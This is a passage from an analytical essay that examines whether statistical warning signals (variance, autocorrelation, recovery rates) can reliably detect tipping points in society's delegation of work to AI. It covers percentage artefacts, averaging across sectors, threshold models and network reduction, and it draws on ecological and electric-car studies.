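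Testing doctors without AI could harm some patients. In the Polish study, endoscopists found growths in 25.3 percent of patients with AI and 22.4 percent without it during the same months. That difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, about 110 of those 3,700 patients would go home with growths that AI would have helped to find. Simulators avoid this harm but take time. The sessions that Casner and colleagues ran lasted about five hours per pilot, so monthly sessions would take each pilot about 60 hours a year.

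Exercises also give people practice, which raises the capacity they measure. A firm with 12 similar teams could reduce this effect by testing a different team each month, so each team practices only once a year. But differences between teams would add noise to the record, so the firm would need larger exercises to detect the same change in recovery.

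## Do percentages produce false warning signals?

Percentages can produce false warning signals and hide real ones. Delegation share, override rate and fallback capacity all lie between 0 and 100 percent, and organizations usually calculate them from a limited number of cases. The variance and autocorrelation of such a percentage depend on its level and on the number of cases, both of which tend to change as AI use spreads. A series can therefore appear to slow down while its recovery rate stays the same.

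### Variance depends on the level

Suppose an accounting firm records n tasks a month, and each has the same chance p of going to AI, independently of the others. The recorded delegation share then varies around p by chance, with a variance of p(1 − p)/n. With 1,000 tasks a month, this gives:

| Underlying share | Typical chance error | Variance, relative to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.44 points | 1 |
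| 10% | 0.95 points | 4.6 |
| 50% | 1.58 points | 12.8 |
| 90% | 0.95 points | 4.6 |
| 98% | 0.44 points | 1 |

If delegation rises from 2 to 10 percent, this variance grows 4.6-fold. In the simple model of slowing down, variance is inversely proportional to the recovery rate. An analyst who attributed the increase to slower recovery would therefore conclude that the recovery rate had fallen by 78 percent, even if it had not changed.

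Above 50 percent, the effect reverses. Suppose delegation climbs from 90 to 98 percent while recovery slows, doubling the variance of delegation's real fluctuations from 0.2 to 0.4 squared percentage points. The chance variance falls from 0.9 to 0.2, so the total falls from 1.1 to 0.6 and the figures look steadier even though recovery has slowed.

This problem hardly affects some percentages. Labor share has stayed between about 53 and 66 percent since 1960, a range in which p(1 − p) hardly changes. The EU's database of content moderation decisions receives about 21 million entries a day, so chance would move the automated share by only about 0.01 percentage points if the decisions were independent. They probably aren't, because a platform can apply one rule to many near-identical listings. If decisions came in batches of 1,000, the chance error would be about 32 times larger, or about a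 third of a percentage point.

### The usual repair can reverse the false trend

Analysts often replace a percentage with its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit. The log-odds are 0 at 50 percent, about −3.9 at 2 percent and 3.9 at 98 percent. A small change in p changes the log-odds by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much. Multiplying the chance variance of p by the square of that factor gives the chance variance of the log-odds, about 1/(n·p(1 − p)).

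The chance variance of the log-odds has p(1 − p) in its denominator, so it falls 4.6-fold when delegation rises from 2 to 10 percent. The transform therefore replaces the false warning with a false sign that no tipping point is near.

A different transform, arcsin(√p), changes 1/(2√(p(1 − p))) times as much as p does. With n cases, its chance variance is about 1/(4n) whatever the value of p, so it is the right choice if the limited number of cases is the main source of noise, but real fluctuations have other sources too.

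Log-odds suit shocks that multiply the odds. If a news story makes everybody slightly more willing to use AI, the share moves much further at 50 percent than at 2 percent, where few people are close to switching. The delegation equation in *The enrichment paradox* works this way because its factor D(1 − D) makes a change in the AI's capability shift the log-odds equally fast at any level of delegation. Other shocks have a fixed size in percentage points, and for these the analyst should leave the percentage as it is. If a client with 3 percent of the firm's tax returns forbids AI for a few months, the share drops by up to 3 points whether it started at 20 percent or 70.

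The next table shows what happens to the variance when delegation rises from 2 to 10 percent and recovery does not change:

| Source of noise | Percentage itself | arcsin(√p) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited number of cases | Rises 4.6-fold | Unchanged | Falls 4.6-fold |
| Shocks that multiply the odds | Rises 21-fold | Rises 4.6-fold | Unchanged |
| Shocks of a fixed number of points | Unchanged | Falls 4.6-fold | Falls 21-fold |

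Most real records probably mix all three, so no single transform is safe.

### A correction from psychology

Psychologists have the same difficulty when people rate their feelings from 0 to 100, because someone whose average is close to 0 cannot have large swings. *Sidelining the Mean* (Mestdagh, Pe and colleagues, 2018) proposes a relative variability index, which divides the standard deviation by the largest one possible at that average. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest variance for a long series with mean M is M(1 − M), which occurs when every value is either 0 or 1. If the only noise comes from having a limited number of cases, n, the index equals 1/√n at every level. When shocks act on the log-odds, the index removes only part of the standard deviation's dependence on the level.

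The correction can change a study's conclusion. In one example from Mestdagh and colleagues, 34 patients with borderline personality disorder and 30 healthy people rated their emotions ten times a day for eight days. The patients' negative feelings clearly varied more by the ordinary standard deviation. When Mestdagh and colleagues used the relative index and also controlled for the average, they found no evidence of a difference. In another example, the relative index of self-esteem significantly helped to predict symptoms of depression once they controlled for average self-esteem, but the ordinary standard deviation did not.

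An analyst could calculate the same index for successive stretches of a delegation record, but would need to know the true limits. If the law reserves 20 percent of decisions for people, delegation cannot exceed 80 percent. At an average of 78 percent, the largest possible variance is 0.78 × 0.02, about 11 times smaller than the usual formula gives. The index also magnifies measurement errors close to the limits, so Mestdagh and colleagues recommend giving observations there less weight. It does not correct for the limits' effect on autocorrelation.

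### More cases raise the autocorrelation

Chance errors in different months are independent of each other, so they dilute a record's autocorrelation, much as the irrelevant variable did in the partly aligned measurement:

measured autocorrelation = true autocorrelation × real variance / (real variance + chance variance)

As AI use spreads, an organization has more AI outputs to review. The chance variance shrinks, and the measured autocorrelation rises toward the true one. Take an override rate of 5 percent whose real fluctuations have a variance of 1 squared percentage point and a monthly autocorrelation of 0.6:

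| Outputs reviewed per month | Chance variance | Total variance | Measured autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 5,000 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.55 |

Converted into a recovery rate, these autocorrelations suggest a fall from 1.7 to 0.6 per month. The true rate is 0.5 throughout.

Satellite records have the same problem. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) warns that autocorrelation may rise when newer, less noisy sensors are added to older ones, and recommends checking that variance and autocorrelation show similar trends. That check would work for the override rate in the table, because its variance falls by two thirds.

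The check can also fail when the level rises. Suppose delegation rises from 2 to 10 percent and the firm records 500 tasks every month. Shocks multiply the odds of delegation, and the log-odds fluctuate with a standard deviation of 0.2 and a constant autocorrelation of 0.6. The variance from real fluctuations then rises 21-fold, while the variance from chance rises only 4.6-fold, so the real fluctuations' share of the total variance grows from 28 to 64 percent. As a result, the measured autocorrelation rises from 0.17 to 0.39, and the total variance rises ninefold. The record passes the check even though recovery has not slowed.

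### When the total changes

A percentage can also change because its denominator does. In the earlier example, the accounting firm's staff could prepare 420 of the 700 returns that AI handled, a fallback capacity of 60 percent. If the firm wins new clients and AI handles 840 returns, fallback capacity falls to 50 percent, though staff can still prepare 420. If client numbers then rise and fall, fallback capacity fluctuates with them and takes as long to recover as they do. Publishing both counts along with the percentage would let analysts see which one changed.

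Shares that must add up to 100 percent cause a related problem. Suppose a hospital makes 60 decisions by AI alone, 30 by people alone and 10 jointly in one month. If it makes 20 more joint decisions the next month and the other two counts stay the same, the shares go from 60, 30 and 10 percent to 50, 25 and 25 percent. The AI-only and people-only shares fall together, although the hospital made as many of each of those decisions as before.

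The statistician Karl Pearson warned in 1897 that dividing unrelated measurements by a common quantity can create correlations between them. If three equally large categories have counts that fluctuate independently and by the same amount, any two of their shares have a correlation of −0.5. With only two categories, the correlation is −1 because the shares add up to 100%. The share of decisions made by people therefore has the same variance and autocorrelation as the delegation share, so finding a warning signal in both provides no more evidence than finding it in one.

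The statistician John Aitchison later developed methods that use the logarithm of the ratio between two categories. In the hospital, the ratio of AI decisions to human decisions is 2 to 1 in both months. But the log-ratio's variance due to chance is roughly 1/(first count) + 1/(second count), so it still shrinks as the counts grow, and the log-ratio is undefined in any month when either count is zero.

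### Views of electric cars

Few researchers have looked for slowing down in social data. *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point* (Boulton, Buxton and Lenton, 2025) did so using the percentage of advert views that went to electric cars on Auto Trader, the UK's largest car-selling website. This percentage resembles a delegation share because it measures how much attention a new technology takes from an old one. The data were daily, ran from the start of 2018 to July 2023, and came mostly from adverts for used cars.

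Boulton and colleagues subtracted a smooth trend and calculated variance and autocorrelation in a moving two-year window. Both rose significantly, which they interpret as a sign that the dominance of petrol and diesel cars was becoming less stable.

Much of the rise in variance could come from the rise in the share itself. Electric cars' share of advert enquiries, a related measure, grew from 0.9 percent in 2019 to 7 percent by 2023. If the share of views grew similarly and events such as fuel price rises multiplied the odds of viewing an electric car, the variance would have risen about 50-fold without any slowing.

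Lennart Baumgärtner, who reviewed the paper for the journal, asked whether the lower limit of zero affected the results. Boulton and colleagues replied that the share never fell below 0.3 percent. That rules out values piling up at zero, but a low share makes the fluctuations smaller long before it reaches zero.

Their significance test does not rule out this explanation either. They shuffled the detrended data 10,000 times and checked how often the shuffled series had a stronger upward trend in variance or autocorrelation than the original. Shuffling scatters the large late fluctuations across the whole period, so a series whose fluctuations grow with its level would easily pass the test. Shuffling also removes the autocorrelation from day to day, whereas the realistic alternative is a market whose autocorrelation is constant. Baumgärtner raised a similar objection and added that a single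 spike affects every window that contains it. The record is too short to hold three two-year windows that do not overlap.

The website as a whole probably has enough views to keep chance errors small. That is less certain for the separate price bands, where the researchers also looked for signals. The number of electric-car adverts grew over the years, and some expensive bands had none for long periods. Growing numbers could raise the measured autocorrelation in these bands, as they do for the override rate. However, most of the trends in individual bands were not significant.

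Boulton and colleagues also measured recovery directly, after five spikes in interest. They counted the days until the share had fallen three quarters of the way back to its lowest value in the ten days before the spike. This took more than six times as long in June 2022 as in November 2020. This evidence is more convincing than the variance, because multiplying all the fluctuations by a constant would change the variance but not the return time. But the researchers acknowledge that they can't test a trend in five values for significance.

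The five spikes also had different causes. The first two followed government announcements about banning new petrol cars, and the other three followed a fuel shortage and two rises in fuel prices. An announcement is over in a day, but high prices can keep people interested in electric cars for weeks. Boulton and colleagues argue that measuring relative changes after each event controls for such differences, but it controls only for the size of a shock, not for how long it lasts.

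The upward trend may have lengthened the later return times too, because the researchers seem not to have removed it before measuring them. Suppose a spike of 1 point fades by 10 percent a day. Without a trend, three quarters of it is gone after 14 days. If the normal level rises by 0.005 points a day, the share takes 18 or 19 days to fall that far, and if it rises by 0.01 points a day, the share never does.

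A companion study of sales, *Evidence of a cascading positive tipping point towards electric vehicles* (Mercure, Lam and colleagues, 2025), found rising variance and autocorrelation in conventional cars' market share before 2020 in China and in the three largest European markets combined, but not in the US. An earlier country-by-country version, Global Tipping Points' *Resilience change prior to the EV transition tipping point* (2023), described the change in Germany's autocorrelation as "not convincing". The contrast with the US is useful evidence, but the level of the market share could also produce it. When a share falls from 99 to 95 percent, its chance variance grows almost fivefold, while a share that stays at 99 percent has no such increase.

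Mercure and colleagues ended their records at the start of 2020 because conventional cars' share began to fall sharply then. Choosing a record because of what happened next can produce false warning signals. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) points out that a stable system can also collapse by chance. As it leaves its stable state, it makes an unusually long excursion, which raises variance and autocorrelation in the last window even though recovery has not slowed. Someone who examines only systems that collapsed will find many such excursions.

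Used electric cars have continued to gain buyers in the UK. Broker News' *Used electric car market at tipping point* (2026) quotes a dealer who put growth at 32 percent in the first quarter of 2026. This growth could happen with or without a tipping point, so it doesn't show what the earlier fluctuations meant.

### Telling a false signal from a real one

The best way to deal with chance errors is to model the counts instead of the percentages. The analyst treats each month's count as the result of n cases, each with probability p, and the log-odds of p follow a trend plus fluctuations that die away at some rate. Because n is known for every month, the analyst can separate chance errors from real fluctuations and estimate how quickly the real fluctuations die away, which is the recovery rate. The model needs an extra term if cases come in batches.

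Another quick check for autocorrelation is to divide the correlation between values two months apart by the correlation between values one month apart. In the simple model, chance errors reduce both correlations by the same factor, so the ratio equals the true monthly autocorrelation. For the override rate, it is 0.6 in every row of the table. But with ten years of monthly data, each measured correlation has a standard error of about 0.09. When the firm reviews only 200 outputs a month, the one-month and two-month correlations are 0.18 and 0.11, too small relative to that error for their ratio to be reliable.

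Analysts should also replace shuffling with simulations of a system that is not tipping. Each simulated record would have the same trend and the same number of cases in each period as the real record, but a constant recovery rate. Analysts can then apply the same detrending and moving window to thousands of these records. If the warning signal trends as strongly in many of them as in the real record, its trend in the real record is weak evidence of slowing down. For the electric-car study, this would require the daily view counts, which belong to Auto Trader and are not public.

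A second set of simulations, in which the recovery rate falls, shows whether the method could have detected slowing. Boettiger and colleagues recommend judging a warning signal by both its missed tipping points and its false alarms, because reducing one usually increases the other. They also note that how analysts aggregate and detrend the data, and which window they choose, can change how well autocorrelation detects a coming shift.

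Where known shocks occur, it is better to measure recovery from them directly, provided the shocks are of the same kind and duration and the analyst removes the trend first. The accounting firm's monthly exercises without AI come close to this. With 400 returns in each exercise, the chance error falls only from 2.4 to 2.0 points as the staff recover from 60 to 80 percent, which is far too little to be mistaken for a halving of the recovery rate.

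## Can averaging across sectors hide a local tipping point?

An average across sectors can hide a local tipping point almost completely if the sectors have little influence on one another. But a smooth average may also reflect a change that really is gradual, which can happen when sectors or people differ enough. In that case, slowing in the average is a false alarm, because no abrupt change follows.

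### One slow sector among twenty

Suppose an economy has 20 equally large sectors that do not influence one another, and an analyst records each sector's delegation share every month. Each sector's share receives one random shock a month and keeps a fraction a of its displacement from one month to the next, so a is its autocorrelation. If the shocks have variance s², the share's variance is s²/(1 − a²).

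At first, a is 0.5 everywhere. Then one sector, perhaps tax preparation, approaches a tipping point and its a rises to 0.95. The average's variance is the sum of the sectors' variances divided by 20², and its autocorrelation is the mean of theirs, weighted by variance:

| | Autocorrelation before | Autocorrelation after | Growth in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax preparation | 0.50 | 0.95 | 7.7-fold |
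| Each of the other 19 sectors | 0.50 | 0.50 | None |
| Average of all 20 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 1.3-fold |

With ten years of monthly data before the change and ten years after it, the rise in tax preparation's autocorrelation is more than five times its standard error. The rise in the average's autocorrelation is about as large as its standard error, and the rise in the average's variance is smaller than its standard error. An analyst who had only the average would probably notice neither. Even the collapse would be easy to miss, because a jump in tax preparation's delegation from 20 to 90 percent would raise the average by only 3.5 points.

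With 100 sectors instead of 20, the average's variance would grow by only 7 percent. Small sectors are even harder to detect, because a sector's contribution to the variance depends on the square of its weight.

Shared shocks do not make the slowdown easier to see in the average. If a recession or a new AI model hits all 20 sectors identically, the 19 healthy ones fluctuate in step and no longer partly cancel. As the twentieth nears its tipping point, the average's variance then grows by only 6 percent, and its autocorrelation rises from 0.50 to 0.54. Bastiaansen, Dijkstra and von der Heydt (2021), in *Partial tipping in a spatially heterogeneous world*, similarly warn that slowing down in the climate may be visible only in the region that is about to change, and not in the global response.

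### A spread of thresholds can remove the jump

In the example above, the tipping point exists and the average hides it. To see how differences can remove a tipping point altogether, suppose that each organization delegates its work once the appeal of AI, plus the influence of others who already delegate, exceeds a threshold of its own. Let x be the fraction that delegates, h the appeal of AI and J the strength of the influence. The thresholds follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of σ. If F(z) is the fraction of organizations with thresholds below z, then

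dx/dt = −x + F(h + Jx)

where a unit of time is roughly how long organizations take to reconsider. If a shock raises x by one point, the extra influence draws in J·f more points, where f is the density of thresholds at the current value of h + Jx. These followers offset part of the recovery, so the recovery rate is 1 − J·f. The density of a normal distribution is at most 0.4/σ. The recovery rate can therefore fall to 0 only if J/σ exceeds about 2.5. Below that value, the average has no tipping point at any h.

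With J = 1, a spread of 0.5 lies on the gradual side of this limit and a spread of 0.3 on the abrupt side:

| Organizations delegating | Recovery rate, σ = 0.5 | Recovery rate, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| 20% | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| 22.5% | 0.40 | 0, followed by a jump to 95% |
| 50% | 0.20 | Skipped by the jump |

When σ is 0.5, the recovery rate falls from nearly 1 to 0.20, then rises again as the remaining organizations switch. This fall is the usual warning signal, but no jump follows. An analyst who measured a recovery rate of 0.4 could not tell whether the economy was about to jump or was less than halfway through a smooth change.

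This is a false alarm about a tipping point, but it correctly shows that the economy has become sensitive. A rise in h of only 0.17 takes delegation from 25 to 75 percent, whereas the same change would require a rise of 0.67 if organizations ignored one another. If h later fell back, delegation would fall back along the same path. When σ is 0.3, by contrast, delegation doesn't jump back down until h has fallen well below the value at which delegation jumped up.

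This model belongs to a family that physicists developed for magnets and later applied to opinions. In *Theory of collective opinion shifts*, Michard and Bouchaud represent each person's choice as −1 or +1 and find that opinion jumps once J exceeds a constant times σ. For a normal distribution, the constant is 1.25. Here it is 2.5 because a switch from 0 to 1 is half as large as one from −1 to +1.

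Researchers looked for the effect of imitation in European birth rates, cell phone sales and the end of applause at concerts. In each case they measured how fast the change was at its peak and how long the peak lasted. Without imitation, a peak that lasts half as long should be twice as high. Close to the critical value of J, it should be only about 1.6 times as high, because height varies with duration to the power of −2/3. The three data sets gave powers between −0.62 and −0.71. Some audiences also stopped clapping all at once, as the model predicts for strong imitation. US crime statistics were inconclusive because the peaks varied too little between states. The results suggest that imitation matters, but they do not give J or σ for any population, and nobody has estimated either for decisions about AI.

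The spread of thresholds could also shrink over time if organizations buy the same few AI systems from the same vendors and learn of their benefits from the same consultants. With J = 1, a fall in σ from 0.5 to just under 0.4 would create a tipping point.

### What happens when places differ and interact

Ecologists have studied the same question with patches of land or water. *Implications of spatial heterogeneity for regime shifts in ecosystems* (2005) covers three models, each of a line of patches that differ in a property such as soil fertility or water level.

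Without exchange between patches, each patch shifts at its own level of stress, and the average across patches declines gradually. When plants or animals can spread between patches, the outcome depends on how the patches are arranged. If good and bad patches are arranged at random, the whole system still collapses abruptly, probably because exchange between unlike neighbors evens out local differences. If conditions change smoothly along a row of patches, the first patch to shift triggers a shift in its neighbor, and so on down the row, so the average changes gradually.

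A gradual change can still be hard to undo. *Implications of spatial heterogeneity for regime shifts in ecosystems* includes simulations without exchange between patches, in which each patch shifted back only when the stress fell well below the level at which it had collapsed. In the threshold model, by contrast, each organization switches back at the same threshold at which it first switched. If lost skill or dismissed staff make each sector's shift hard to reverse, human influence could decline smoothly on average and still be very hard to restore.

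Bastiaansen and colleagues show how exchange between locations determines whether a system tips in one large shift or several small ones. In one of their models, local conditions vary along a line, and the overall stress μ rises everywhere. Their equation implies that, without exchange, the most exposed location would tip at μ ≈ −0.12 and the least exposed at 0.88. With very strong exchange, the whole line would tip together at 0.38. With intermediate exchange, the line can tip in steps, because part of it can settle in the new state while the rest stays in the old one, with a stable boundary between them.

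A system can tip in many steps. *Optimisation of tipping pathways in a spatially heterogeneous world* (2026) describes a system with eight tipping points. The researchers calculated which changes to local conditions would best postpone the fifth, and moved it from μ = 0.32 to μ = 1.0. If sectors influence one another in a comparable way, a government might slow the spread of delegation by protecting human decisions in a few well-chosen sectors.

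Randomness can also turn an abrupt shift into a much smoother and easily reversible one, as Villa Martín, Bonachela and colleagues (2015) found in *Eluding Catastrophic Shifts*. Pacific Standard's *How to See Disaster Coming* gives random variation in rainfall or in the distribution of plants as examples, and notes that abrupt shifts remain possible. In *Demographic noise can promote abrupt transitions in ecological systems*, Majumder, Das and colleagues (2021) found nearly the opposite for small populations, where chance births and deaths can cause an abrupt collapse even when a large population with the same interactions changes smoothly. If hiring and departures work similarly, a ten-person accounting office could suddenly lose its ability to work without AI while the profession as a whole lost it gradually.

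Local differences do not always protect a system. Pinto-Ramos and Martinez-Garcia (2025), in *How spatial patterns can lead to less resilient ecosystems*, modeled dryland plants that affect their neighbors more strongly in one direction, as on a slope. When this asymmetry was strong enough, patchy vegetation collapsed at a lower level of stress than uniform vegetation. Influence between sectors is often asymmetric too. For example, a software supplier can change how its customers work more easily than they can change how it works.

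### Slowing without a jump, and a jump without much slowing

The false alarm in the threshold model is an example of a general objection to warning signals, which is that they also appear before smooth changes. In *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions*, Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues (2013) used a standard model of grazed vegetation and varied only how much vegetation the land could support. As grazing increased, the vegetation collapsed abruptly with a limit of 10 but declined smoothly with a limit of 2. Variance and autocorrelation rose in both cases, though less steeply in the smooth one. Their equation implies that the recovery rate falls from 1 to 0 in the abrupt case, but in the smooth case it falls only to 0.5 and then rises again. An observer therefore has little basis for telling the two cases apart until the recovery rate has fallen by half.

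Kéfi and colleagues conclude that slowing down indicates growing sensitivity to disturbance, whatever kind of change follows. It is still a useful sign for human influence, because a society that responds strongly to small shocks is worth watching even if it has no tipping point. But slowing alone doesn't show that the loss of influence will be sudden or irreversible.

In a system spread over space, a patch that has tipped can invade its surroundings while they are still stable. Weissmann and Shnerb (2015), in *Predicting catastrophic shifts*, simulated vegetation whose tipping point lies at a stress of 250. Large patches of bare soil, which random disturbances can create, start to spread at about 222. At that stress, the recovery rate the paper's equation gives for uniform vegetation is still 22 percent of its value without stress.

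They propose tracking clusters instead. In their simulations on a grid of 100 by 100 sites, large clusters of vegetation tended to grow and small ones to shrink before an abrupt change, while the reverse tended to happen before a gradual one. An analyst could similarly check whether large groups of people who still work without AI hold together while isolated people start using it. That would require data on who works with whom, and nobody has tested the method on organizations.

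### A changing mix of sectors

An average can also appear to slow down when no sector has changed at all. Suppose 18 of the 20 sectors recover quickly, with a monthly autocorrelation of 0.3, and two recover slowly, with an autocorrelation of 0.9. All receive independent shocks of the same strength. Over the years, eight of the quick sectors shrink away and eight slow ones of the same size replace them:

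| | 2 slow sectors | 10 slow sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the average, relative to the first column | 1 | 2.1 |
| Autocorrelation over one month | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Autocorrelation over two months, divided by that over one | 0.67 | 0.86 |

The average shows the full warning signal even though every sector recovers as fast as before. The ratio in the last row is a good check for chance errors, but it fails here. In the first column it is 0.67, which is not the autocorrelation of any sector.

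In the extreme form of this effect, adding up many series with different recovery rates can produce long memory, as the economist Clive Granger showed in 1980 (Haldrup and Vera-Valdés, 2015, *Long Memory, Fractional Integration, and Cross-Sectional Aggregation*). In a series with long memory, autocorrelation declines so slowly with time that no single recovery rate describes it. According to *Long memory models*, this requires enough individual series that hardly recover at all. Two kinds of sector are not enough, but they still make autocorrelation last longer. With two slow sectors, the average has an autocorrelation of about 0.10 over 12 months, while a single series that starts at 0.51 would have almost none.

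Long memory is common in the kinds of data analysts might use. *Time Series Analysis with Long Memory in View* discusses it in US food prices and English opinion polls. An analyst could protect a national delegation share from changes in the mix of sectors by fixing each sector's weight at its value in one year. This would not help if the mix changed within a sector, as when hospitals grow and small clinics close.

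### A hundred simulated people and one average person

*The enrichment paradox* compares its averaged equations for skill and delegation with its simulation of 100 people. The equations predicted 46 to 152 percent more skill loss than the simulation. If the simulated people lost 20 points, for example, the equations would predict a loss of 29 to 50.

The researchers attribute the gap to differences between people. People who happen to delegate little keep practicing and stay skilled, which raises the average, whereas the equations treat everyone as the average person. The gap was largest near the threshold, where chance can make some people dependent and not others. At an AI capability of 0.85, average skill in the simulation was 0.59. In principle, this could mean that everyone had lost 41 percent of their skill or that 41 percent of people had lost all of it. In the second case, a firm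 could still ask its skilled staff to train the others.

Part of the gap may also arise because the simulations generally include occasional AI outages, which force people to practice, while the averaged equations have none. The simulated people all have the same learning rate, forgetting rate and sensitivity to peers, and everyone influences everyone else equally. They differ only in their starting points and chance events, so the comparison does not test whether a wide spread of thresholds could remove a jump.

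The supplement, unlike the main text, puts the threshold near 0.85 in both the equations and the simulation. But the threshold in the equations depends on where they start. It is below 0.85 if they start where the simulation does and well above 0.85 if they start from almost full skill, so they aren't reliable for predicting when a real population would tip.

### When the average is good enough

Strong links between sectors make the average a better guide. Let each sector recover at its own rate k, and let the others pull it toward the average at the rate m. Suppose k is 1 in 19 sectors and 0 in the last, which would therefore be at its tipping point if it stood alone. The slowest recovery anywhere in the economy then depends on m:

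| Strength of the links, m | Slowest recovery rate | Movement of the troubled sector, relative to each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Only the troubled sector moves |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 182 times as far |
| 1 | 0.78 | 5.5 times as far |
| 10 | 0.94 | 1.1 times as far |

With weak links, the slow movement takes place almost entirely inside one sector, and only data from that sector would reveal it. With strong links, the other 19 sectors hold the troubled one in place, so it cannot tip alone, and the average hides little. If ten sectors lost their own recovery, a strongly linked economy would recover at a rate of about 0.5, and the average would show it. (Where a few sectors influence the rest much more than others do, a weighted average may work better.)

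Strong links between sectors also create a risk that the whole economy tips at once. Hastings and colleagues describe fragmented habitats that tip as a whole only when exchange between the fragments exceeds a critical strength. In the threshold model, stronger links (a larger J) also turn a gradual change into a jump. The average is therefore most informative when sectors would tip together, which would do the most damage, and least informative when they would tip one at a time.

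Sector data can show whether sectors fluctuate independently or move together. The variance of the average of 20 equal sectors is a twentieth of a typical sector's variance if they fluctuate independently, and about equal to it if they move together. Sectors may move together because they are linked or because they share shocks. To distinguish these causes, an analyst can look for disturbances that begin in one sector. For example, if a strike leads one sector to delegate more and its suppliers follow some months later, the sectors are probably linked.

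Differences between sectors may also provide a warning signal. Fernández and Fort (2009), in *Catastrophic Phase Transitions and Early Warnings in a Spatial Ecological Model*, simulated a grid of unequal cells under stress that rose over 1,000 steps. The variance across cells peaked about 110 steps before the variance over time in average biomass, partly because the variance over time had to be calculated from a window of past values. However, average biomass had already fallen by almost half when the variance across cells peaked, so even this signal came late.

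Some sectors also matter too much to be averaged with others, however strong the links between them. If emergency dispatchers could no longer work without AI, an outage would endanger people even if the other 19 sectors could still work without it. A statistical agency that publishes only a national delegation share should therefore at least keep the sector figures, since nobody can reconstruct them from the average.

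## Can a network of sectors be reduced to one number?

A network of sectors can sometimes be reduced to one number. When the sectors follow the same rules and are in similar states, a suitable weighted average of their states, called the network's effective state, behaves much like a single sector, so one equation can describe it. But this approximation is often least accurate near a tipping point, and applying it to society would require data that mostly do not exist.

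### From many equations to one

In 2016, Gao, Barzel and Barabási published a method for replacing a whole network with one equation. In their model, each node (here, a sector of the economy) has a state xᵢ, which changes according to

dxᵢ/dt = F(xᵢ) + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ G(xᵢ, xⱼ)

F describes how a sector would change on its own. G describes how the state of sector j affects sector i, and Aᵢⱼ is the strength of that link. If x is human influence in a sector, on a scale from 0 to 1, F might cover how hospitals train their own staff, and G might cover how they respond when their software suppliers let AI make more decisions.

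Kundu, Kori and Masuda (2022), in *Accuracy of a one-dimensional reduction of dynamical systems on networks*, go through the derivation, which has four steps:

1. Write the total effect on a sector as the strength of its incoming links times the average effect per unit of strength.
2. Assume that this average is the same for every sector. It can then be taken over the whole network, with each sector counting in proportion to its outgoing links.
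3. Replace the average of the effects with the effect of an average sector.
4. Average the equations of all sectors with the same weights, and again replace the averages of F and G with their values at the average state.

What remains is

dx/dt = F(x) + βG(x, x)

where x is the effective state, the average of the sectors' states weighted by their outgoing links. β is the average strength of their incoming links, with the same weights. The network affects the equation only through β. F and G determine the value of β at which the system tips, so an analyst who knows F and G can see how far a particular network is from that value.

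Take a small economy in which software is the hub, linked equally in both directions to hospitals, banks and schools. These three spokes have no links to one another. Software has three links and each spoke has one, so software gets half of the total weight and each spoke a sixth. Human influence starts at 0.9 everywhere. If it falls to 0.3 in software alone, the plain mean is 0.75, but the effective state is

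(3 × 0.3 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 6 = 0.60.

If it falls to 0.3 in hospitals alone, the plain mean is again 0.75, but the effective state is 0.80. The coupling is β = (3 × 3 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 6 = 2. This is higher than the average of 1.5 links per sector because the best-connected sector gets the most weight.

### Where the steps go wrong

Gao and colleagues assumed that every node follows the same F and G, that links are positive, and that a node's number of links is only weakly related to how many links its neighbors have. The nodes' states also have to be close together.

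The small economy breaks two of these assumptions. Hospitals are linked only to software, so they respond to its state of 0.3 rather than to the average of 0.60. The sectors' states are also far apart, which matters whenever F or G is curved. If F contains x², for example, the weighted average of x² is 0.45, while the square of the average is 0.36. If software were at 0.55 and the spokes at 0.65, the two figures would be 0.3625 and 0.36, and the difference would hardly matter.

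The method fails completely for one common kind of link, in which sectors pull one another toward a common level. In that case G(xᵢ, xⱼ) = xⱼ − xᵢ, so G(x, x) is 0. As Kundu and colleagues point out, the network then vanishes from the single equation, even though it still shapes the real system. The sectors in the earlier example of an economy with one troubled sector were linked this way. Organizations that copy one another's use of AI might be too.

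Kundu and colleagues tested the method on five models, including models of the spread of an infection, gene activity and the growth of species that help one another. They ran each model on two networks of 500 nodes. Every node in the first network had eight links, while the second averaged about eight links per node but had a few highly connected hubs. They removed nodes at random and compared the effective state of the remaining network with the level the single equation predicted.

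The errors were generally larger in the network with hubs, and they mostly grew as the nodes' states became more spread out. In three models, they were small except near the tipping point. In two of those three, the single equation also misplaced the tipping point. But it located the infection model's threshold accurately, so how well the equation works depends on F and G as well as on the network.

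Uneven links are another source of error. Tu, Grilli and colleagues (2017), in *Collapse of Resilience Patterns in Generalized Lotka-Volterra Dynamics and Beyond*, studied a standard model of interacting species with random link strengths. They found that the number of nodes must be large compared with the ratio of the strengths' standard deviation to their mean. For strengths drawn independently, their formulas imply a typical error of about ratio²/N^1.5 in a network of N nodes:

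| Standard deviation of link strengths, relative to their mean | 20 sectors | 100 sectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 10% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 28% | 2.5% |

Errors are larger if strong links in one direction tend to come with strong links in the other, as they may between large industries. But Tu and colleagues also found that some links can be negative, as long as the average is not close to zero. This helps because some sectors may react against delegation elsewhere. For example, a newspaper might advertise that people write all of its articles because its rivals use AI.

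Their most worrying result is that the single equation could have a stable state even when the network it was reduced from had none. An analyst who looked only at that equation would conclude that the network was safe.

### How many numbers a network needs

In *Spectral dimension reduction of complex dynamical networks*, Laurence, Doyon and colleagues (2018) looked for the weights that make a single equation as accurate as possible. They expanded F and G around the average and chose weights to cancel the largest errors. These weights form an eigenvector of the matrix of links, normally the one with the largest eigenvalue. With them, a sector counts for more if it influences sectors that themselves count for a lot. Gao and colleagues' weights are a special case that works for random networks in which a sector's number of links is unrelated to its neighbors' numbers of links.

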